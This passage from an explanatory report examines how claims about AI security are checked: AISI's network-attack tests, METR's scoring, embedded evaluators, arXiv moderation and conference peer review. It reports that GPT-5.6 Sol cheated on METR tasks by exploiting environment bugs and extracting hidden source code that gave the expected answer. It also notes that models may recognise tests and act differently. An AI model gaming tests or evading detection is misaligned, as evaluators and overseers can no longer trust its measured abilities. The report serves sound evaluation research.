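The two ranges overlap between 31 and 60%. Overlap alone does not rule out a real difference, so it helps to compare the two results directly. If the versions were equally good and the nine successes fell by chance among the twenty attempts, the two sets of ten would still differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. With fifty attempts each and the same success rates, the ranges would be 19 to 44% and 46 to 72%, which do not overlap. Running that many attempts would have been expensive, because AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each one.

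Anyone can do this arithmetic because AISI published the number of attempts. If it had reported only that the success rate rose from 30% to 60%, readers could not have known whether the figures were based on ten attempts or a thousand.

AISI had other evidence that the newer version was better. The newer version completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had not been able to complete it. The April post does not give the number of failed attempts on that network, so the same calculation is impossible.

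The interval also covers only random variation between repeated attempts on the same network under the same conditions, not how results might differ on another network. AISI notes that its simulation differs from a real company's network because nobody is defending it and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more might do better.

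The April post is less informative about access. AISI explains that it explicitly directed the model to attack and connected it to the network, but does not mention whether Anthropic's safeguards were on or whether Anthropic could have stopped publication.

Small differences in such tests quickly become news. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "matches" Mythos Preview, based on GPT-5.5 completing 2 of 10 attacks and Mythos Preview 3 of 10. (In AISI's May post, GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10.) On separate expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. In AISI's April post, Mythos Preview scored 73%, which would have put it ahead.

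Readers also had to keep track of which version of Mythos Preview had been tested. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some people had judged the model no better than GPT-5.5 because they relied on tests of the early version. The later version, which Anthropic released to participants in its restricted-access programme, was much stronger. AISI says that a later version of the same model can noticeably change its estimate of what the best models can do.

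### One model, three scores

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a score can depend on a rule, even one the tester publishes. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, judged by how long a skilled person would take, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, refers to the person's working time, not the model's.

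GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and had to decide how to count it.

| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
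|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not stated |

There is a case for each rule. Counting cheating as failure suits someone who wants to know whether the model will do a job properly, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a high score. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets the answer by any means, which might be what the tester wants to know in a hacking test.

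METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its standard rule also depends on catching the cheating, since any it missed would count as success and raise the estimate. METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. OpenAI had supplied those other scores, so METR was relying partly on the developer whose model it was testing.

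AISI ran into the same limit with its own time horizons for hacking, which it measures at an 80% success rate. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had to cap each attempt at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. It discloses the cap and warns that the resulting estimates understate what the models can do.

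AISI also published a check on its estimate that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months before Mythos Preview. It recalculated the estimate leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. By November, METR had put the difficulty of measurement in a headline. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter of robustness checks and an appendix on how METR estimates the difficulty of its tasks.

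### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Such evaluators could watch a model's training, talk to staff and examine how the company uses its own models.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding outside testers in AI companies. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model still in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.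 METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and agrees that outsiders need deep access to internal systems to check that a model hasn't just learned to avoid detection. Apollo had an interest in the outcome because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but that interest does not affect the argument about timing.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. By mid-October Anthropic had also given employee-level access to a team of six from METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. It again covered the speed of AI research, but its terms would matter just as much for a security claim. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on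 what was missing.

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said this material could help other AI developers catch up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers got a firmer assurance that the conclusions were METR's own than they had under the June agreement with OpenAI, but they still could not judge whether the evidence supported those conclusions. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

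OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord that it and other companies had signed in late September.

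### Are the testers independent?

The most obvious problem is that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation and has run a joint business group with the firm since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

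Testers can be more independent of the companies they assess if they refuse payment, as METR did for Opus 5.5. Anthropic has also discussed trials with non-profit organisations that would bring their own funding. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, with founding members of the Frontier Model Forum contributing first. This would make assessors less dependent on the individual companies they assess, though the industry would still be paying.

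Even an unpaid tester needs the company's permission for access, so it has the same reason as Wijk and colleagues to worry about losing future invitations if its report is harsh. METR replies to doubts about company review that developers have to be able to share technical secrets without having them published, and that such trials are worth running before anyone has settled the rules for formal oversight. That is a good reason for a company to check a draft for secrets, but a weaker one for giving it a legal power to block conclusions, even if OpenAI did not use that power.

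Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, but if staff do hold back, an evaluator may never learn which records to ask for.

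The amount of work also limits what outside testers can check. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compared METR's team with the resident examiners at large banks, who are more numerous and have decades of practice behind them. In his experience, two security auditors will find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest unexamined. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, considered METR's access exactly the kind of oversight that people had been asking for. Both can be right, because a small team can confirm that a problem exists, but its lack of findings in areas it never reached is very weak evidence that those areas are sound.

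### Reporting standards and audit duties

Several groups have tried to settle in advance what a report should contain. STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025, sets out what developers should disclose about the tests in their model reports so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the tests were. Its first version covers chemical and biological dangers, but the same questions about runs, scoring and model versions arise in cybersecurity. AEF-1, from a group of testing organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for testers' independence, access and openness.

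Governments have also published guidance. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's ministry for innovation and science, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents, since an ordinary customer and a skilled attacker may get very different results from the same model. AISI's April post largely does this by describing its test as representing an attacker who already has a way into a poorly defended network. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* in July 2026. The network considers outside evaluators crucial to trust in advanced AI.

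These standards and guidelines are voluntary for developers, and so is the White House accord in which companies committed to using independent external auditors. In Illinois, audits become a legal requirement in 2028.

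## Preprints on arXiv

Outside testers such as METR may need a developer's approval before they publish. An independent researcher who posts a preprint on arXiv usually needs only arXiv's approval. arXiv is a free online server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists have shared papers since 1991. It became an independent non-profit in July 2026 and holds more than three million papers. Its staff and volunteers screen each paper before it appears, but they do not check whether the results are correct.

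### From submission to posting

A first-time author needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same subject area. Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that an academic email address was enough until January 2026. The endorser should know the author or have seen the paper, and should check that the paper suits the subject area. arXiv does not expect endorsers to read the paper in detail or verify the work.

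Volunteer moderators, usually with a doctorate in the field, look at the paper next. They check that it is in the right category, that it appears to be original research of interest to others, and that its text, figures and references meet basic standards. They may decline a course project, a research proposal or a plagiarised paper. They may also decline a paper with falsified data, but they do not rerun experiments, so they would have to spot the problem by reading. A moderator might well notice that a paper on a new jailbreak never describes its method, but would not try the jailbreak.

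arXiv stresses that moderation is not peer review, and its moderators give authors no feedback. Authors can appeal against a rejection, though arXiv sometimes wants a conventional journal to accept the paper before it will consider the appeal.

Since February 2026, arXiv has also required an English version of every submission, partly because moderators cannot judge papers in languages they do not read. According to Physics Today, the announcement drew more than 45 comments opposing the rule, which arXiv's administrators called a record.

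arXiv gives a paper its permanent identifier when it announces the paper to readers. Its help page *Availability of submissions* explains that authors cannot get the identifier in advance or have it back-dated. If an author submits a paper on 30 September and moderators hold it for a week, it gets an October identifier. Outsiders therefore know by when a claim was public, which helps when two groups both say they found a flaw first.

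Authors can replace a paper with a corrected version at any time, although after the fifth version arXiv accepts only one replacement a week. Each version has a number and a date, and the earlier ones stay online. Authors can also withdraw a paper. arXiv then posts a notice and normally leaves the previous versions available. It considers deleting a paper only if the submitter had no legal right to license it. If a posted paper breaks the rules, arXiv may withdraw it or add a comment describing the concern.

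### What checkers gain

Anyone with an internet connection can read a preprint, including security engineers without library subscriptions. Preprints can also appear months before the work is presented at a conference. In one paper, researchers used stronger attacks to defeat defences that others had published (see "Testing published defences again"). They posted it on 10 October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, so the preprint let anyone relying on those defences learn of the problem ten months earlier.

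Ten months is also long enough for a developer to withdraw the model snapshot a paper tested. But one paper does not establish the usual gap, and the reviewers must have finished some time before the conference. Moderation also takes time, and Gault quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that the flood of poor submissions can delay good papers by days or weeks.

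The numbered versions let a reader see how a claim has changed. If the first version of a paper reports an attack success rate of 90% and the third reports 60%, a reader can find out when the figure changed, compare the two descriptions of the method and ask the authors about the difference. A company, by contrast, can edit a report on its own website without leaving the old text online. Anthropic acknowledged its correction to the espionage summary, although it was not required to do so.

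Critics can also publish on arXiv, as Nicholas Carlini did in 2024 with his rebuttal of Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples. They do not have to convince a conference that a rebuttal is new enough to accept. But arXiv does not normally attach a rebuttal to the paper it criticises, so someone who reads only the original may never learn of it.

### What a preprint need not contain

arXiv does not require authors to release code, prompts, data or logs. Many do so anyway, but a preprint can claim that an attack succeeds 95% of the time without giving readers any means of testing the figure. The dated record then preserves the claim without making it any easier to check.

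Authors who post a paper on arXiv do not have to answer criticism of it. A conference can refuse a paper until its authors deal with an objection, but nobody on arXiv has that power over a paper that is already public. If the authors do not reply, readers cannot easily tell whether they accept the criticism, disagree with it or have moved on to other work.

Reporters can read a preprint as soon as experts can, so the first news stories may appear before anyone qualified has examined the claim. If the authors later lower a figure in a new version, those stories may still give the old one. Anthropic's mistaken request rate spread in the same way.

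Public criticism also depends on someone having time to read the papers. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (2026) cites Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, who says he could not get through each day's new papers without AI tools to pick out the most valuable. A security preprint that goes a year without a rebuttal may have survived close scrutiny or may never have had a careful reader, so the lack of a rebuttal is better evidence for a famous paper than for an obscure one.

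### Too many papers

Submissions to arXiv roughly doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years. The 2025 figure below comes from RMF24, and the others come from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of its latest limit.

| September | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
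| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| 2025 | 26,646 | 30% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 51% |

September 2026 was an unusually busy month for arXiv. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) gives a total of 270,685 submissions for the first nine months of the year, or about 30,000 a month. That was 30% more than in the same period of 2025, a smaller rise than the September figures suggest.

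The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet, reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while those elsewhere doubled. Gault seems to be mistaken in applying the sixfold increase to all of computer science.

Cutts (2026) reports in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* that about 300 volunteers moderate these papers. If they shared the work equally, each would have had about 135 submissions in September. Xataka puts the number of volunteers at 150 to 300, so the load could have been up to twice that. The September submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, roughly one for every four or five papers.

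Some of the bad papers are easy to recognise. Ralph Wijers, Dietterich's predecessor as chair of the advisory council, described a four-page submission with fifty subsections, some of which contained no text at all. Bad papers that look polished are harder to recognise. Singh (2025), writing for the research institute Data & Society, argues that a polished presentation no longer means what it once did, because language models can produce the form of a scholarly paper. This matters to moderators because they have only the paper to judge by.

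AI also helps people do sound research faster, so not all of the growth in submissions is junk. Authors may use AI if they disclose it and the work meets arXiv's standards. But arXiv says that many of the new submissions fall short, and complains of thin papers and of single studies split into several papers.

### Surveys, and a one-year ban

On 31 October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting most survey articles and position papers in computer science unless a peer-reviewed journal or conference had already accepted them, and authors must supply proof of acceptance. According to The Decoder, arXiv said such papers used to be rare and good, but language models had made them one of the easiest kinds to mass-produce. Many were little more than annotated bibliographies.

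Under this rule, a survey of known attacks on AI systems now has to pass peer review before it can appear on arXiv, but a paper claiming a new attack or defence does not. The rule may well save moderators' time, as arXiv intended, but it adds no check on the experimental claims that most need one.

In May 2026, Dietterich announced that authors could lose access to arXiv for a year if they submitted AI-generated text without checking it. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as references to papers that do not exist or leftover remarks from the model, like a note telling the author to fill in the real experimental results. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator flags the violation, a section chair has to confirm it, and the authors can appeal.

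Accounts differ on what happens after the one-year ban. ETV Bharat reports that all later submissions must first pass peer review. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask to return, and that only some of them must first submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers. He also said that arXiv holds all co-authors responsible for a paper if they agreed to be listed. For a team of thousands, arXiv would leave it to the team to find and punish the member who posted the paper without clearance, though it might suspend that person as well. CERN Courier describes the ban as stricter enforcement of existing policy rather than a new rule.

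Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on such a scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv uses software to find suspect papers and lets readers report others. Sigurðsson said the tools soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt, and that testing and deploying new ones takes a lot of work.

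An invented reference is good evidence that the authors did not check their text, and anyone can confirm in a few minutes that the reference does not exist. An invented experiment is much harder to prove. A paper with real references and made-up attack results could get past this rule, and readers would have no code or logs to check unless the authors published them.

### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month. A separate limit of three papers awaiting a decision at once dates from 2024. Moderators could already slow down individual authors who submitted too much, but the new limit applies to everyone in every subject. Boboris calls it a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

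A paper counts only against the person who uploads it, not the co-authors. Rejected papers count because they also take up moderators' time, but papers that an author pulls before they appear do not. New versions of a paper fall under the separate weekly limit, so authors can still correct a mistake after using up both submissions. A rebuttal posted as a new paper counts, so a researcher who has uploaded two papers in October and then finds a serious error in someone else's would have to wait until November, ask a colleague to upload the rebuttal or publish it elsewhere.

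Large groups can avoid the limit fairly easily by having different co-authors submit their papers, which a researcher working alone cannot do. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects big collaborations to do this, and Avasthi (2026) points out that paper mills, businesses that produce bogus papers for sale, can do it too.

Avasthi mainly objects that the limit is aimed at the wrong people. Dietterich himself says that a relatively small share of authors submit large numbers of poor papers, but the limit also restricts a student posting thesis chapters and a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work. Avasthi adds that arXiv has not said under what conditions it would lift the limit.

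She would prefer arXiv to use AI to handle the volume, and discloses that she had Claude organise her own post. Under her proposal, papers that link their claims to data, code and a record of the work would move quickly, and papers that readers would have to take on trust would wait for closer inspection. Software could also recalculate a paper's statistics from its data.

That would give AI security authors a reason to release more of what a checker needs. But recalculation is a form of reproduction, so it would miss errors in the original scoring. Authors who withhold attack code for safety reasons might also have to wait longer than those who publish everything.

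Cutts is more sympathetic to the limit, because more papers do not necessarily mean more progress. She notes that several journals and conferences have adopted similar limits, and that the Center for Open Science has paused all submissions to its general preprint server. As of 21 October, arXiv had not announced any change to its limit.

### How many preprints pass review later?

Nobody appears to have measured how much AI security work never gets past the preprint stage, or how often papers in the field change between the first preprint and the published version. The surveys by Olszewski and colleagues and by Evertz and colleagues cannot show either, because both covered papers that conferences had already accepted.

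Authors can add a reference to the published version on a paper's arXiv page, but they do not have to. A preprint without one might still be under review, or it might have been rejected, never submitted, or published under a different title. To count how many AI security preprints from a given year were later published, a study would have to search for each one in conference proceedings and journals, and allow several years for slow cases.

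Measuring the changes should be easier, since arXiv keeps the first version and a researcher could compare its main figures with those in the published paper. But the researcher couldn't tell from a changed figure whether a reviewer had asked for the correction or the authors had found the mistake themselves. That would also require the reviews, which some conferences publish and others keep private.

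## Peer review at security and machine-learning conferences

A paper must satisfy several other researchers to appear at a leading security or machine-learning conference. These reviewers can ask for changes or reject it. They judge the written paper and seldom run the code.

### From submission to decision

*Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the four leading security conferences typically chose papers at the time. Authors had two to four submission deadlines a year. The programme chairs, who run the selection, first removed papers that broke the submission rules or had no clear application to security. They then assigned the remaining papers to reviewers on the programme committee, who are volunteers from universities and industry, mainly by reading abstracts and introductions.

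Three to five people typically reviewed each paper. Review was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. Some conferences rejected the weakest papers after a first round. The remaining authors could sometimes answer the reviewers' criticisms in a rebuttal, and the committee then discussed some papers at length. It could accept a paper, reject it or ask for a revision. When it asked for a revision, the reviewers told the authors what to change, and the conference published the paper if they made the changes by a deadline.

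Preprints make it harder to keep authors anonymous. A reviewer who has seen a paper on arXiv, or a post about it on social media, already knows who wrote it. Two of the reviewers whom Soneji and colleagues interviewed worried that this could affect a reviewer's impartiality.

In 2021 NeurIPS was the largest of the machine-learning conferences discussed here, and it had a single submission deadline. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who ran the review process as programme chairs, describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* Authors submitted 9,122 papers by 28 May, and more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers read them. By 3 August almost every paper had at least three reviews. Authors had a week to respond, and could then continue the discussion with reviewers online. They learned the decisions on 28 September, when the conference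 accepted 2,334 papers, about a quarter. Review was again double-blind, but committee members could recommend only acceptance or rejection, not revision.

NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers afterwards, but those of rejected papers only if the authors agreed. ICLR makes its reviews and discussions public for all papers. If an ICLR paper proposes a defence, outsiders can check whether a reviewer asked for a test against an adaptive attack and how the authors replied. Soneji and colleagues do not mention published reviews in their account of the security conferences.

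There is little good evidence on how long reviewers spend on a paper. In 2021, NeurIPS asked reviewers to enter their hours, but Beygelzimer and colleagues do not report the answers. At NeurIPS 2014, most reviewers had four papers and none had more than five. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) found that reviews submitted late in 2014 were shorter and gave higher scores, though the reviewers were less confident in them.

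Security reviewers also complained about their workload, particularly those who served on several committees at once. Of the 21 people Soneji and colleagues interviewed, 18 had passed reviews on to someone else, often a doctoral student. Ten said they supervised every such review they submitted.

### What reviewers look for

Soneji and colleagues randomly invited 70 of the 313 people who had served at least twice on the committees of the four security conferences between 2015 and 2019, and 21 agreed to be interviewed. When asked what criteria they used to judge a paper, 19 mentioned novelty and only nine mentioned correctness. Seven wanted a complete evaluation, and six wanted good writing.

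The other twelve may still care whether a paper is correct, since the question was open-ended and some may have thought correctness too obvious to mention. But the answers suggest that a correct paper with nothing new in it, such as a replication, will have trouble getting accepted. Burcham, Al-Zyoud and colleagues, in *Characterizing Scientific Reporting in Security Literature*, found relatively few replications among the papers at two of these conferences in 2015 and 2016. Many of the papers, all of which reviewers had accepted, also lacked a clear statement of the research objectives or of the reasons the results might not hold.

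Peer reviewers are usually not responsible for checking a paper's code. According to Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, many top security conferences have a separate group examine the code and data, but authors can choose not to take part (see "Code, data and appendices: what papers release and whether it works"). The 2021 NeurIPS review form had no question about whether the reviewer had run anything, but it did require a confidence score from 1 to 5. A score of 3, "fairly confident", meant that the reviewer had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details, and only a 5 meant that they had.

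A careful reviewer can catch some problems from the text alone. For example, they can object to a comparison if the paper reports that its own jailbreak got 392 tries and the rival jailbreak got one. But they will probably never know if a bug in the code counted refusals as successes.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Each time, the programme chairs picked about 10% of submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. In 2021, the reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper.

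| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with split decisions | 26% | 23% |
| Share expected if committees chose at random | 38% | 35% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee did not support | 49% | 51% |

(The 580 papers in 2021 include 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.)

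The committees agreed on about three papers in four, which sounds respectable until one remembers that most papers are rejected. Two committees that each accepted a share *p* of the papers at random would disagree on a share of

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The average acceptance rate at NeurIPS in 2021 was 22.7%, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 35% of the papers. The real committees disagreed on 23%, but about half of the accepted papers would still have changed if NeurIPS had repeated the process with other reviewers. The committees were even less consistent about which papers to highlight. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, with three papers in common.

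Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that reviewing had become more arbitrary as the conference grew, though many researchers believed it had. The conference received more than five times as many papers in 2021 as in 2014. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that in 50 cases authors replied only to the committee that had scored their paper higher, which may have skewed the comparison a little.

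Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later examined where the disagreement came from. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The "quality" part is whatever the reviewers of a paper had in common. From about 6,000 scores, Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much each part varied (its variance) and got 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion. Chairs can correct for leniency, because a harsh reviewer is harsh with every paper. Of what remains, the reviewers share about half:

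1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) ≈ 0.50

More reviewers per paper would average out some of the personal opinion, but in Cortes and Lawrence's simulation each additional reviewer helped less than the one before.

### Disagreement and correctness

Two committees may both believe a paper's results and still split on whether they are interesting enough. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the split papers about them. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45% the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Excluding decisions that a committee had marked as close lowers the share of split decisions in 2021 from 23% to 16%.

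Sometimes, however, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. When the committees disagreed on a paper, NeurIPS accepted it unless it had a fatal flaw, such as an error in a main result that the authors could not easily fix. It rejected four of the 203 split papers on those grounds. That small share reflects only the flaws that one of the committees noticed and considered fatal, because the experiment could not count errors that both missed.

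Agreement also doesn't show that a decision was right. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. Their decisions would match perfectly but be worthless. In AI security, two committees could easily agree to accept a defence because neither has thought of the attack that breaks it. Sabre, for example, was an accepted defence (see "Testing published defences again"). The "quality" in Cortes and Lawrence's formula is also only what reviewers agree on, so it may include a shared mistake.

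There was no list of correct papers to check against, so Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with each paper's citation count seven years later. They found no significant correlation among the 414 accepted papers and a weak one (0.22) among the rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Citations are a poor measure of correctness in security, though, because a defence may be cited many times by papers that break it.

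These experiments covered machine-learning papers of all kinds, and the numbers may differ at security conferences. Six of the reviewers Soneji and colleagues interviewed complained of randomness there, mostly over papers that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Some said that authors exploit this by resubmitting a rejected paper to one conference after another, almost unchanged, until they get lucky. One reviewer did not blame authors for doing this, because it works. Readers of a paper from a top conference usually cannot tell how many other committees had rejected it, or why.

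### Common errors in 30 accepted papers

Another way to judge peer review is to look for errors in the papers it accepted. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) did this in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They examined 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences, all of which used machine learning for a security task such as detecting malware or network intrusions. The study first appeared as a preprint and was published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022.

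Arp and colleagues listed ten common errors. Two researchers checked each paper against the list, then discussed it with a third, and they decided doubtful cases in the authors' favour. Every paper had at least three of the errors. The most common was sampling bias, in which the data do not represent the real problem. It affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, in which a model learns from information it would not have in practice, affected 73%. For example, a malware detector might be trained on samples that appeared later than those it is tested on.

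More than half of the papers had an unsuitable threat model, usually one that left out attacks on the machine-learning system itself. Similar numbers tested their system only in the laboratory or used a misleading performance measure. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases.

Arp and colleagues repeated some experiments without such errors to see how much they mattered. Researchers who build detectors for malicious Android apps often take most of their harmless apps from Google's store and most of their malicious ones from Chinese app stores. In Arp and colleagues' tests, an established detector called Drebin missed 3.6% of the malicious apps when trained on data of this kind, and 15.4% when the malicious apps also came from Google's store. The detector trained on apps from different stores had partly learned to tell the stores apart, and one of its five strongest signs of a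 harmless app was the web address of Google's store.

Drebin's overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because there were ten harmless apps for every malicious one. A reviewer who saw only the accuracy would have had no reason to worry. Arp and colleagues give a similar warning about false alarms. Given 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless events, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events will raise 99 correct alarms and 100 false ones.

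These figures do not mean that 90% of the papers reached false conclusions, since an error may be partial or make little difference. Arp and colleagues considered all 30 papers valuable. They chose the papers to cover a range of topics rather than at random, so the percentages may not hold for the conferences as a whole. The original authors' replies give the judgements some support. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of them, and 49 answered. All 49 accepted that their paper might have at least one of the errors, and on average they agreed with 63% of the specific findings.

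Reviewers need to ask where the data came from, because rerunning the code would not have exposed most of these problems. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends that researchers read Arp and colleagues' list before designing an experiment.

Heye and colleagues had a language model look for the errors in the text of the same 30 papers. For seven of the errors, it scored above 92% on F1, a measure that falls if a program misses affected papers or flags sound ones. But when 90% of papers contain an error, a program that flags every paper scores about 95%. A larger and more varied set of papers would be a better test.

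### What peer review adds

The best argument for peer review is probably that authors improve their papers to get through it. Security reviewers told Soneji and colleagues that being able to ask for a revision had made them more constructive, because they now looked for ways to fix a promising paper instead of reasons to reject it. They might ask for another experiment or for stronger evidence behind a number. Soneji and colleagues' own paper went through a major revision, and they thank the reviewer who guided it. Still, 13 of their 21 interviewees spoke negatively of the system as a whole, and four spoke positively. The paper's title compares peer review to democracy, a comparison made by an interviewee who considered the system flawed but saw nothing better to replace it.

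Reviewers also catch serious errors, as the four papers with fatal flaws show. NeurIPS had to expand its reviewing effort by about 10% to provide the second committees in that experiment. In an ordinary year, each of those four papers would have had only one committee, and it would have been a matter of luck whether that was the committee that found the flaw.

Conferences can also check a paper's ethics, which matters for research that involves attacks or private data. In 2021, NeurIPS had 105 ethics reviewers, who commented on papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged for concerns such as privacy and security. But reviewers were unsure what to flag. Of the papers that went to two committees, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, and they agreed on only three. The flags weren't purely random, since chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one.

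### Reviews written by language models

The number of papers has kept growing. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* reports 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, more than twice as many papers as NeurIPS had in 2021. Many reviewers used language models for help. In November 2025, some authors noticed that the reviews they received were oddly long or asked for unusual statistics. Graham Neubig, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher, offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference's papers and reviews for AI-written text.

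Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting such text, took up the offer. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that AI wrote 15,899 of the reviews entirely and played some part in more than half. Pangram also ran its detector on the ICLR 2022 reviews, which were written before ChatGPT existed, and it classified none of them as fully AI-written.

That is good evidence that the detector rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI. It is weaker evidence for the 21% figure, because the 2022 reviews included none in which a person wrote the criticisms and a model reworded them. Counting some of those reviews as fully AI-written would make the figure too high, while missing AI-written reviews that a person had disguised would make it too low. Pangram also profits from concern about AI-written text, though anyone can examine the results because ICLR's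 reviews are public and the company posted its findings.

Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. He takes this as a sign that reviewers let the model judge the papers as well as write the reviews, because using AI only to polish prose should not change the score. He may be right, but reviewers who use AI heavily could also be more generous to begin with. Emi adds that AI-written reviews tend to ask for more of what a paper already has, such as a larger test set, and to miss deeper problems. For a paper on a new defence, the reviewer most needs to ask whether a determined attacker could get around it.

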